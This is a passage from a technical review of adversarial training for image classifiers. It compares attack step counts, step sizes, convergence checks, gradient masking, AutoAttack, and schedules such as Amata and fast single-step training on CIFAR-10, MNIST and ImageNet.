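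FOSC never exceeds 2ε‖g‖₁, so it can also be low because the gradient g is small. An image that the network classifies with extreme confidence may therefore have a FOSC near zero before the attack has made any progress.

### How far the steps can reach

Some attacks take too few steps to reach the best perturbation. Crossing the whole allowed range from a random start requires Kα ≥ 2ε, where K is the number of steps, α is the step size and ε is the perturbation limit. With steps of ε/6, that takes 12 steps, as Wang and colleagues note. Starting from the clean image halves the number of steps needed.

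| Attack | Step size | Steps needed | Steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | ε/30 | 60 | 40 in training, up to 100 in testing |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ε/4 | 8 | 7 in training, up to 20 in testing |
| Wang and colleagues, FOSC groups | ε/4 | 8 | 10 |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | ε/4 | 8 | 20 |

An attack that narrowly misses the requirement may not be much weaker. In the seven-step CIFAR-10 attack, a pixel falls short only if it starts within 2 brightness units of the end of its range opposite the one the attack is pushing it toward. This happens for one pixel in eight, and the shortfall is at most 2 units. On MNIST, most pixels are black and the contest rules do not allow brightness below zero, so those pixels have a range of only 0.3, which 40 steps of 0.01 can cross.

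Even an attack that meets the requirement may not move a pixel far enough. If the gradient changes sign along the way, a step in the wrong direction uses up two steps, because another has to undo it. With ten steps of ε/4, a pixel that must cross the whole range needs eight of them, so it can take only one wrong step.

### Why PGD cycles, and when to stop it

Signed steps of fixed size can move back and forth across a peak forever, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. In an image, the projection can hold a pixel at the edge of the budget, but a pixel whose best value lies inside the budget keeps overshooting that value.

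Suppose an attack can change each of two pixels by up to 1, in steps of 0.25, and the loss falls with distance from (1.5, 0.1), a point outside that budget. Starting from zero, the first pixel reaches 1 after four steps and stays there. The second should stop at 0.1, but it alternates between 0.25 and 0. From the fourth step on, the attack therefore alternates between (1, 0) and (1, 0.25). It stays within one step size of the best allowed point, (1, 0.1), but never reaches it.

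Doldo and colleagues use such repeats as a stopping rule.

1. After each step, stop if the network misclassifies the image.
2. Otherwise, compute a short code that identifies the current perturbation and compare it with the codes from earlier steps.
3. If the code has occurred before, stop and record that the attack failed.

Later steps could only repeat the cycle, so the rule gives the same robust accuracy as the full attack. Doldo and colleagues confirmed this on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, allowing up to 1,000 steps per image.

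| Dataset | Networks | Reduction in total steps | Median steps on images PGD failed to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% | 72 to 578 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% | 33 to 442 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2% to 96% | 34 to 1,000 |

On eight of the networks, the attack on a typical robust image began to repeat itself within 90 steps. On the other four, it was still reaching new points after 400 steps, and on two of those it usually reached the step limit. The new points rarely produced new errors. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps, and the mean was below eight on every network.

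### Doubling the number of steps

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend testing for convergence by doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack fools more images. If it does, the original attack was too short. They estimate that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but cite a case that needed a million.

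The attacks that Mądry and colleagues used in training had not converged by this standard. Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. The network was already trained, so this result does not show whether training with 20 steps would have made it more robust. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues varied both the number of steps in each run and the number of restarts.

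| Steps per run | Robust accuracy, one run | Robust accuracy, 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Extending a single run from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while 20 restarts of the shorter attack lowered it by 2.8 points. The restarts took more computation, but they also explored other peaks in the loss, which a longer run usually cannot do. An attack can therefore pass the doubling test and still fail on images that the model would misclassify after a restart.

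### False plateaus from gradient masking

Extra steps are also no help when the gradient gives no useful direction. In gradient masking, perturbations that would fool the network exist, but its gradients do not point towards them. Doubling the number of steps does not expose the problem, because the extra steps follow the same uninformative gradients. Tiny gradients caused a related failure in Mianjy and Arora's Euclidean attack on the logistic loss, making an ordinary network look robust. Training with a single-step attack can lead to gradient masking.

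The MNIST network in the contest may have had a mild form of it. Mądry and colleagues inspected its first layer and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of those 3 outputs zero for pixels below a brightness threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 and the budget is 0.3, no allowed change can bring a pixel of brightness 0.05 over the threshold, so the network is truly insensitive to it. A pixel of brightness 0.2 also has a zero gradient through that filter, but raising it to 0.5 would change the output. Random starts help because some put the pixel above the threshold.

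Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for masking with attacks that do not use the network's gradients. These attacks have less information than PGD, so they should fool the network on fewer images. If they fool it on more, masking is the likely explanation. In the *mnist challenge* results, Square Attack, which is gradient-free, lowered accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts. But PGD with better starting points lowered it to 88.13%, so the gradients were still useful.

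*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran this check on classifiers that compare an input with training examples, and on two kinds of neural network. It used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from changes in the loss at nearby inputs. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except the Laplace RFC, which the paper concludes has masked gradients. FOSC may also help. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, Li and colleagues proposed it as a diagnostic after they found that masking had led to overestimated robustness in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

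A transfer attack is another check. It computes perturbations on a different network with informative gradients, then tries them on the defended one. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used several of these checks on a CIFAR-10 classifier built from coupled oscillating units with random initial states. They had not trained it on adversarial examples.

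| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50, 100 PGD steps | 70.59% |

Increasing PGD from 50 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD. These results suggest that PGD had nearly converged and the gradients were informative. But the transfer attack, which didn't use the classifier's gradients, lowered accuracy by another 5.5 points, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least one image in 20.

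Habibi and colleagues take the steady fall in accuracy with more PGD steps as a sign of informative gradients, but accept that stronger attacks may reduce accuracy further. Besides gradient masking, noise could have weakened their PGD attack, because it averaged each gradient over only five random initial states. The Square Attack result is also weak evidence here, because Carlini and colleagues warn that randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks.

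### What stronger attacks add to PGD

AutoAttack, an ensemble by Croce and Hein, changes the step size, the loss and the type of attack. Its main component, APGD, adapts its step size and detects oscillation, which addresses PGD's cycling. The ensemble adds two attacks of other kinds in case APGD fails. For all but one of more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

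The contribution of the adaptive step size is less clear. Doldo and colleagues compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR networks, using the cross-entropy loss for both. The two attacks were within about 1.2 points of each other on three networks, and APGD was weaker by 7 to 11 points on the other four. They did not tune either attack, and they recommend using both.

The choice of loss has a more consistent effect. Suppose a network gives scores of 10, 7 and 4 to three classes and the first is correct. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.05. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the decision unchanged but shrinks the loss to about 10⁻¹³. Signed steps ignore a gradient's size, but one this small can round to zero in the computer's arithmetic, which leaves no sign to follow. AutoAttack therefore also uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

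DLR = −(true class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, it is −3/6 = −0.5 at either scale. A targeted version replaces the highest wrong-class score with the score of a chosen wrong class and uses a slightly different denominator. The attack then runs once for each of several wrong classes.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured the difference on adversarially trained networks. Every run in the table took 100 steps under a budget of 8/255. Their hybrid attack starts with cross-entropy, moves away from an unlikely class for a few steps, and then maximises DLR.

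| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% |

On CIFAR-100, changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to targeted DLR lowered measured robust accuracy by 5.3 points. The targeted attack took almost six times as long because of its repeated runs, but the hybrid came within 0.2 points of it in about the time of a single run.

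More steps on the original loss do not close this gap. Both papers tested apparently the same large CIFAR-100 network, which had 75.22% clean accuracy. Doldo and colleagues measured 48.19% robust accuracy after up to 1,000 steps of cross-entropy PGD, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 48.12% after 100 steps of cross-entropy APGD. Targeted DLR reduced robust accuracy to 42.70%. The cross-entropy attacks had plateaued, but maximising that loss is not the same as finding a misclassification, as Robey and colleagues' linear example showed.

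AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. RobustBench lists a classifier with an added neural differential-equation layer that kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once the evaluation included perturbations transferred from the network it was built on. The accuracy of another defence, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack had 30 restarts. The leaderboard lists 44.04% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, less than 2 points below the 45.8% they measured with 20 steps of PGD.

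## Image classifiers trained with different numbers of attack steps

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained networks with six values of K to see whether longer attacks also produce more robust networks. They used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a wide residual network with 36 million parameters (WideResNet-28-10). They tested every network with the same combination of MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn, and two versions of APGD, restarting each attack 5 or 10 times.

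Robust accuracy rose from 47.91% after training with 4 attack steps to 50.05% with 8, 50.80% with 10 and 51.31% with 16. The paper's text gives the first gain as 2.59 points, but the accuracies in its table differ by 2.14 points. The later gains of 0.75 and 0.51 points match the table.

Chance could explain part of the last gain, from 10 to 16 steps. Accuracy varied by ±0.23 points across ten repeats of 10-step training. The 10-step figure is the average of those repeats, while the 16-step figure comes from the better of two networks, which Gowal and colleagues picked using held-out images. But the same increase in steps also raised accuracy by 0.46 points in a second set of runs with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, so a small real gain seems likely.

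On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues raised the number of attack steps K from 10 to 40 while keeping the step size at ε/6, and the resulting networks were about equally robust to PGD. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) compared training with the attack used by Mądry and colleagues, which takes seven steps of 2 brightness units, to training with an attack that takes two steps of 8 units. Under a 100-step test, the networks kept 47.2% and 46.2% accuracy, respectively.

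Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer residual network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 5 to 30 attack steps and a budget of 16 units in training, then tested the network with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. Using 5 steps instead of 30 reduced robustness by 3.3 points with one training recipe and nearly eliminated it with another.

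Few recent papers compare different numbers of attack steps. *TAET* (2025) varied the number from 5 to 40 on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Ye and colleagues ran smaller comparisons on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as baselines for their method.

| Experiment | Data | Step size (brightness units) | Test attack | Robust accuracy by number of training steps |
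|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10, 5, 2.5, then 1.8 | APGD and MultiTargeted | 1: 33.48%; 2: 47.75%; 4: 47.91%; 8: 50.05%; 10: 50.80%; 16: 51.31% |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and unlabelled images | 10, 5, 2.5, then 1.8 | APGD and MultiTargeted | 1: 41.79%; 2: 53.93%; 4: 55.49%; 8: 57.93%; 10: 58.41%; 16: 58.87% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | PGD, 10 to 40 steps | 10 to 40: very similar |
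| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 8 for two steps, 2 for seven | PGD, 100 steps | 2: 46.2%; 7: 47.2% |
| Xie and Yuille, attacked images only | ImageNet | 1 for 30 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps | 5: 35.9%; 10: 36.8%; 20: 38.2%; 30: 39.2% |
| Xie and Yuille, clean images mixed in | ImageNet | 1 for 30 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps | 5: 0.0%; 10: 3.2%; 20: 13.6%; 30: 20.9% |
| *TAET* | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 1 | AutoAttack | 5: 19.77%; 10: 31.17%; 20: 31.36%; 30: 33.17%; 40: 32.20% |
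| Ye and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | PGD, 20 steps | 2: 31.70%; 10: 47.31% |
| Ye and colleagues | MNIST | – | – | 10: 68.07%; 20: 85.23%; 40: 90.56% |

### Step size and reach

The results look inconsistent partly because the number of attack steps, K, often determines how far the attack can move a pixel. With a budget of 8 units and a random start, the attack must be able to move a pixel 16 units in total, because it may start at one end of the allowed range and need to reach the other.

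Gowal and colleagues changed the step size along with the number of steps. Their attacks of 1, 2 and 4 steps all had a reach of 10 units. They did not shrink the steps below a certain size, so the reach grew to about 14 units with 8 steps and 18 with 10. The gain of 2.14 points from 4 to 8 steps therefore reflects both extra gradient computations and a longer reach. From 10 to 16 steps, where reach is no longer a constraint, the gain is only 0.51 points.

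Their shortest attacks had the same reach but different numbers of steps. Going from one step of 10 units to two steps of 5 added 14 points, while going from two steps of 5 to four of 2.5 added only 0.16 points on the standard data and 1.56 with the extra images.

How far an attack can move a pixel also explains Wang and Zhang's result. Their two-step attack could move a pixel 16 units, slightly more than the seven-step attack's 14. The two-step attack recomputed the gradient less often but could still reach any part of the budget.

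The attack in *TAET* starts almost exactly at the clean image, so it only has to move 8 units to reach the limit of the usual budget. Five steps of 1 unit are too few to cover that distance, but ten are enough. Robust accuracy rose by 11.4 points when the number of steps went from 5 to 10. Going from 10 to 40 steps added only 1 more point, and the 40-step network did slightly worse than the 30-step one.

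The large gains that Ye and colleagues report on MNIST may have the same cause. If they used the usual budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, 10 steps could move a pixel by at most a third of the budget, and 20 steps by at most two thirds.

An attack can be a poor choice for training even if it has enough steps to cross the whole perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues also fixed K at 20 and varied the step size. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and steps of ε/8 gave the least robust. At ε/8, crossing the budget from one edge to the other takes 16 steps, and the remaining four allow for only two wrong steps and their corrections.

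### When the training recipe decides

The effect of the number of attack steps varied much more between training recipes on ImageNet than in any comparison on CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille used the same network, budget and test for every recipe. When they trained only on attacked images, cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered robust accuracy from 39.2% to 35.9%. When every batch also contained the clean versions of the images, the same cut lowered it from 20.9% to about zero.

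They attribute the weakness of training on both clean and attacked images to batch normalisation. The two groups produce different statistics inside the network, so a mean and variance computed over the whole batch fits neither group well. To test this, they kept separate statistics for each group and left the rest of the network unchanged. Robust accuracy rose from 20.9% to 38.3% with 30-step training, and from zero to 31.2% with 5-step training.

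The explanation accounts for the low robustness of the mixed recipe, but it does not directly show why short attacks make the problem so much worse. It also seems to depend on the budget, because networks trained on mixed batches with a budget of 8 units instead of 16 withstood strong attacks without separate statistics.

The small loss with attacked images alone is surprising if the short attacks kept the default step size of 1 unit. Five such steps can move a pixel by at most 5 of the 32 units between the two ends of the budget. Random starting points may have partly made up for this, since they already put most pixels some distance from their clean values.

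### Differences that weak tests miss

Wang and Zhang tested their two networks with attacks of several lengths. The gap between the networks was 0.1 points under FGSM, 0.7 with 7 steps of PGD, 0.9 with 20 steps and 1.0 with 100. From the FGSM result alone, the five extra training steps would appear to have had no effect.

In one of the ImageNet experiments, the benefit of training with more attack steps became clear only under a much longer test attack. Xie and Yuille trained networks with adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes a network for giving different scores to the clean and attacked versions of an image. Under a 10-step test attack, a network trained against 10-step attacks kept 47.3% accuracy and one trained against 30-step attacks kept 48.8%. Under a 2,000-step attack, the first fell to 3.3% and the second to 23.0%, so the gap grew from 1.5 points to 19.7.

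Even 20 attack steps can be too few to test a network's robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained one very large network with MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images. The network kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under their full set of attacks.

The size of the error depends on the data and the network. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1 percentage point of the full ensemble that RobustBench uses. Xie and Yuille's ImageNet test is still lenient in another way, because its attack must make the network predict one randomly chosen class out of 1,000, which is harder than causing any misclassification.

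These differences matter for the apparent conflict between Gowal and colleagues, who found a gain of half a point beyond 10 steps, and Wang and colleagues, who found practically none. Wang and colleagues tested their networks only with PGD, in the same range of settings they used for training. A half-point difference would be easy to miss in such a test, and Wang and colleagues do allow that more steps may bring marginal gains.

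### What each extra step costs

An ordinary training update needs one forward pass through the network, which computes its output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that each attack step adds another forward and backward pass. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training.

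Ye and colleagues' timings fit this rule well. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 2,100 seconds and training with 10-step PGD took 23,108 seconds, or 11 times as long. In *TAET*, each additional attack step added about 6 seconds to every pass through the data, whether K was 5 or 40.

The next table compares the gains from more attack steps with the extra computation they require. The extra computation is calculated with the K + 1 rule, except for TAET, where it comes from the measured times.

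| Change in training attack | Extra computation | Gain in robust accuracy (points) | Gain per added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 4 to 8 steps | 80% | 2.14 | 0.54 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 8 to 10 steps | 22% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 10 to 16 steps | 55% | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Wang and Zhang, two large to seven small steps | 167% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Xie and Yuille, attacked images only, 5 to 10 steps | 83% | 0.9 | 0.18 |
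| Xie and Yuille, attacked images only, 10 to 20 steps | 91% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Xie and Yuille, attacked images only, 20 to 30 steps | 48% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| *TAET*, 5 to 10 steps | 57% | 11.40 | 2.28 |
| *TAET*, 10 to 30 steps | 145% | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| *TAET*, 30 to 40 steps | 30% | −0.97 | −0.10 |

On CIFAR-10, each step after about the tenth adds roughly a tenth of a point or less. The gains on ImageNet decline more slowly, perhaps because the budget is twice as large and 30 steps of 1 unit are not quite enough to cross it.

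Extra computation can improve robust accuracy more when it is used for something other than attack steps. When Gowal and colleagues added the unlabelled images, they processed about twice as many images in total, and robust accuracy with 10-step attacks rose by 7.6 points, from 50.80% to 58.41%. This doubled the computation, whereas adding six attack steps increased it by 55% and gained half a point. A larger network with 186 million parameters gained 2.1 points, though each step required much more computation.

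Debenedetti and colleagues compared 320 CIFAR-10 networks that varied in size, loss, activation function, training length, use of synthetic images and number of attack steps (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10). They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and fitted a statistical model to predict it from these settings. The three most useful predictors were the use of synthetic images, the loss and the number of parameters. The number of attack steps was not among them, even though the comparison included one-step training. They used at most 10 attack steps in training, so the results do not show what longer attacks would add.

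They also estimated how the best robust accuracy grows with total training computation. In their fit, accuracy is proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times as much computation would raise an accuracy of 50% to only about 51%. The estimate describes the training methods they tried, and better methods or more data can give higher accuracy than it predicts.

The leading models support this. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 65.87% for the best network of Gowal and colleagues, who used 10-step attacks by default, and 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps. Gowal and colleagues credit a larger network, additional data, a smoother activation function and averaging the weights during training. The most robust model on the leaderboard, at 73.71%, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024),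 which trained a still larger network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The paper also estimated the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. A network chosen this way beat the previous record holder by about 1 point with the same training computation and less than a third of the parameters.

### Weak attacks at the start of training

All the comparisons so far keep K fixed throughout training. Wang and colleagues suspected that well-converged attacks could do harm early in training. They measured FOSC, which is zero when an attack has reached a stationary point, at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at the two later epochs. PGD was therefore converging most closely when the network had learned least, and they took this as a sign that the network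 might be overfitting to strong attacks.

To test the idea, they replaced 10-step PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and kept PGD for the other 100. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. The later attacks also converged better, with the share of training examples that had a FOSC value between 0 and 0.1 rising from less than 30% to more than 35%.

The result shows that training does not need an accurate attack at the start, and by the K + 1 rule the change also saves about 14% of the computation. It is weaker evidence that convergence itself is harmful. FGSM differs from 10-step PGD in more than how closely it converges, since its single full-sized step tends to push pixels to the edge of the budget. FOSC can also be low because the gradient is small, so the low values at epoch 10 may be due more to the network being early in training than to the attack.

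### The dynamic schedule

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a schedule that controls convergence directly.

1. Set a FOSC threshold of 0.5 at the start of training and lower it steadily to zero by epoch 100.
2. Run PGD on each batch for at most 10 steps, computing FOSC for every image after each step.
3. Stop changing an image as soon as its FOSC value falls below the threshold.
4. Update the model on the resulting images.

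At epoch 50, the threshold is 0.25. During the last 20 epochs, it is zero, so nearly every image gets all 10 steps.

Wang and colleagues compared the schedule with standard adversarial training and with curriculum adversarial training, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2018. The curriculum method starts without attacks and raises the number of PGD steps during training. Wang and colleagues object that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, because attacks with the same number of steps reach very different FOSC values on different images. The C&W attack in the table maximises the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss.

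| Test on CIFAR-10 | Small network: standard | Small: curriculum | Small: dynamic | Wide network: standard | Wide: curriculum | Wide: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.31% | 72.40% | 72.17% | 87.3% | 77.43% | 85.03% |
| FGSM | 48.65% | 50.47% | 52.81% | 56.1% | 57.17% | 63.53% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40.02% | 40.12% | 42.40% | 45.8% | 46.06% | 48.70% |
| C&W | 36.33% | 35.77% | 37.26% | 46.8% | 42.28% | 47.27% |

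The dynamic schedule did best under every attack, with its largest advantage under the weakest one. On the wide network it gained 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD and 0.5 under C&W. The curriculum method gained almost nothing under PGD, and on the wide network it lost 4.5 points under C&W. The standard wide network's 45.8% is also the figure Mądry and colleagues had published for their own network, so differences in training settings may contribute to the gap.

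Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on transferred attacks, which they computed on a separate network. Under transferred 20-step PGD, the small dynamic network was 6.4 points more accurate than the standard one. But it was also 5.9 points more accurate on clean images, and the transferred attacks barely lowered either network's accuracy, so most of its advantage comes from higher clean accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

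The advantage of starting with weak attacks shrank when Wang and colleagues trained and tested with smaller perturbation budgets, and it was smallest at 2/255. They attribute this to the inner maximisation being easier at smaller budgets, which leaves less for a schedule to improve.

### Amata

The dynamic schedule is meant to improve robustness and does not save time, whereas *Amata*, the method of Ye and colleagues, is meant mainly to reduce computation. Amata increases the number of steps linearly from K_min to K_max during training and shrinks the step size so that the product of the two stays the same. On CIFAR-10, training begins with 2 steps of 10 units and ends with 10 steps of 2 units. Every attack therefore has a reach of 20 units, more than the 16 needed for a budget of 8, which avoids the weakness of short attacks with small steps.

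To motivate the schedule, Ye and colleagues use a loss with one parameter θ and one input x:

L(θ, x) = θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/(θ² + 1)

For a fixed θ, this function is a downward parabola in x with its peak at x = θ. A gradient step of size (θ² + 1)/2 lands on the peak. Training moves θ towards zero, so the ideal step size shrinks, from 2.5 at θ = 2 to 0.5 at θ = 0. If the product of step size and step count is held constant, the number of steps must then grow fivefold.

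But in this example a single step of the right size already solves the inner maximisation. The calculation supports smaller steps later in training, but the number of steps increases because of the decision to hold the product of step size and number of steps constant.

Ye and colleagues also plotted the loss around training images and saw it become steeper as training went on, which is a more direct reason to use more attack steps late in training. They then trained the same 18-layer residual network with several methods on the same computer.

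| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 1.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 6.4 |
| Dynamic schedule | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 7.3 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 89.30% | 41.34% | 41.16% | 4.1 |
| *Amata*, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 4.0 |

*Amata* was about as robust as 10-step training and took 62% of the time. This is close to the 64% (7/11) predicted by the K + 1 rule, since its schedule averages 6 steps. *Amata*'s 0.31-point advantage under PGD is about as large as the variation Gowal and colleagues saw between repeated runs, so it is not good evidence of greater robustness.

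Increasing the number of steps during training also shortened training on other datasets. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, a schedule from 10 to 20 steps cut the time by around 30%. The network kept 28.3% accuracy under a 100-step attack, compared with 28.5% after training with 20 steps throughout. On MNIST, a schedule from 5 to 40 steps reached 91.47% robust accuracy in 698 seconds, while constant 40-step training reached 90.56% in 1,086 seconds.

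### Stopping each attack early

Friendly adversarial training, which appeared in 2020, varies the number of attack steps by image instead of setting one schedule for the whole dataset. It stops the attack on each image once the network misclassifies it, or shortly afterwards. An image near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, therefore gets a small perturbation after only a step or two, while one far from the boundary can get the full attack.

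The approach assumes that a perturbation far beyond the boundary makes an image needlessly hard to learn. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues, its clean accuracy was 4 points higher than that of 10-step PGD, but its robust accuracy was 6 points lower. They suggest that the examples it produces are so close to the boundary that their loss is too small for effective training.

Friendly training does better on RobustBench, where it has 53.51% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy, has 53.08% with the same type of network and a marginally smaller budget. The two methods' clean accuracies are within half a point of each other. Friendly training therefore stayed robust under a strong attack, but only slightly more so than a good method with a fixed number of attack steps.

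### How the gains held up

When Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison, the dynamic schedule's advantage over 10-step PGD shrank to 0.44 points under a 20-step test, compared with the originally reported 2.9 on a wide network. Under C&W, the dynamic schedule was 4 points worse. Although it stops some attacks early, it also took longer than ordinary 10-step training, because a batch keeps going until its slowest image meets the threshold and the FOSC check after every step adds work.

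Their C&W results need some caution because C&W was not consistently the stronger attack. Several networks had higher accuracy under C&W than under PGD. A test with AutoAttack would be more informative, but RobustBench has no entry for the dynamic schedule, curriculum training or *Amata*.

Later training with fixed-length attacks has surpassed the original results. The wide dynamic network kept 48.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% under a considerably stronger set of attacks, using ordinary 10-step training and no extra data. The early schedules are now mainly useful as evidence about when accurate attacks are needed.

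Some other methods from the same period lost much more accuracy under stronger tests. Wang and Zhang concluded from their two-step experiment that small input gradients might matter more than strong attacks, and built a fast method around that idea. They reported 63.7% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but RobustBench lists the method at 29.35% under AutoAttack, well below the older seven-step network that it had appeared to beat.

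RobustBench lists LAS-AT, a 2022 method that learns the settings of the training attack, at 57.61% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the network of the same architecture that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra data. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, however, *TAET* measured almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack for LAS-AT (36.15%) and standard adversarial training (36.09%).

*TAET* delays attacks longer than curriculum training did. It trains on clean images alone for the first 40 of 100 epochs, then switches to 10-step attacks with a loss designed for uneven classes. Robustness to PGD was close to zero at the switch but rose quickly, and eventually passed that of a network trained with the same loss but with attacks from the start. The paper estimates that the delay saves about 39% of the computation. Its results support the view that early attacks are unnecessary, at least for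 data with uneven classes.

The paper also reports that raising the step size from 1 unit to 3 at K = 10 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.17% to 37.74%, but accuracy under PGD only from 35.11% to 36.20%. One of the two accuracies for the larger step looks doubtful, because AutoAttack is normally the stronger test and a network should not do better against it than against PGD.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also gives a more specific reason why stopping some attacks early does little damage. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, could push into the wrong class. They then trained new networks, applying either that small perturbation or none to these boundary images. Robustness hardly changed, and the small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack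 on the remaining images instead reduced robustness substantially.

This agrees with part of the reasoning behind friendly adversarial training, which also gives small perturbations to images near the boundary. The experiment varied the size of the perturbation rather than the number of steps, so it does not show how closely an attack should converge. But it suggests that the average K over a batch is a crude measure of what training needs, because full-strength attacks matter much more for some images than for others.

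The full method in *Robust Alignment* uses smaller perturbations for boundary images and adds a penalty that encourages consistent predictions. On the 18-layer network, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% with ordinary PGD training to 47.94%, and clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69%. These are averages over three runs, with a spread of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Because the method changes the loss as well as the attack, the 1.2-point gain in robust accuracy can't be attributed to the weaker attacks alone.

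## Single-step training and its sudden loss of robustness

By the K + 1 rule, training with a single attack step takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, far less than training with a multi-step attack. For years researchers saw little use in single-step training because networks trained with plain FGSM often resisted FGSM but no stronger attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived the method with a small change to the attack.

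1. Start each perturbation at a random point inside the budget.
2. Take one signed step of 1.25ε, which is 10 brightness units for a budget of 8.
3. Clip the result back to the budget and update the model on it.

They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
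|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 units from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| One step of 8 units from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 units from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16 units from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Seven-step PGD did 4.6 points better than the best single-step run when both used the same faster training schedule. Wong and colleagues conclude that training does not need strong attacks, and they call their single-step method as effective as PGD training. It is as effective if compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published.

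On MNIST, single-step and PGD training produced nearly equal robustness. For small networks and a perturbation budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues could compute the exact robust accuracy with an optimisation solver. It was 96.8% after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### What the collapse looks like

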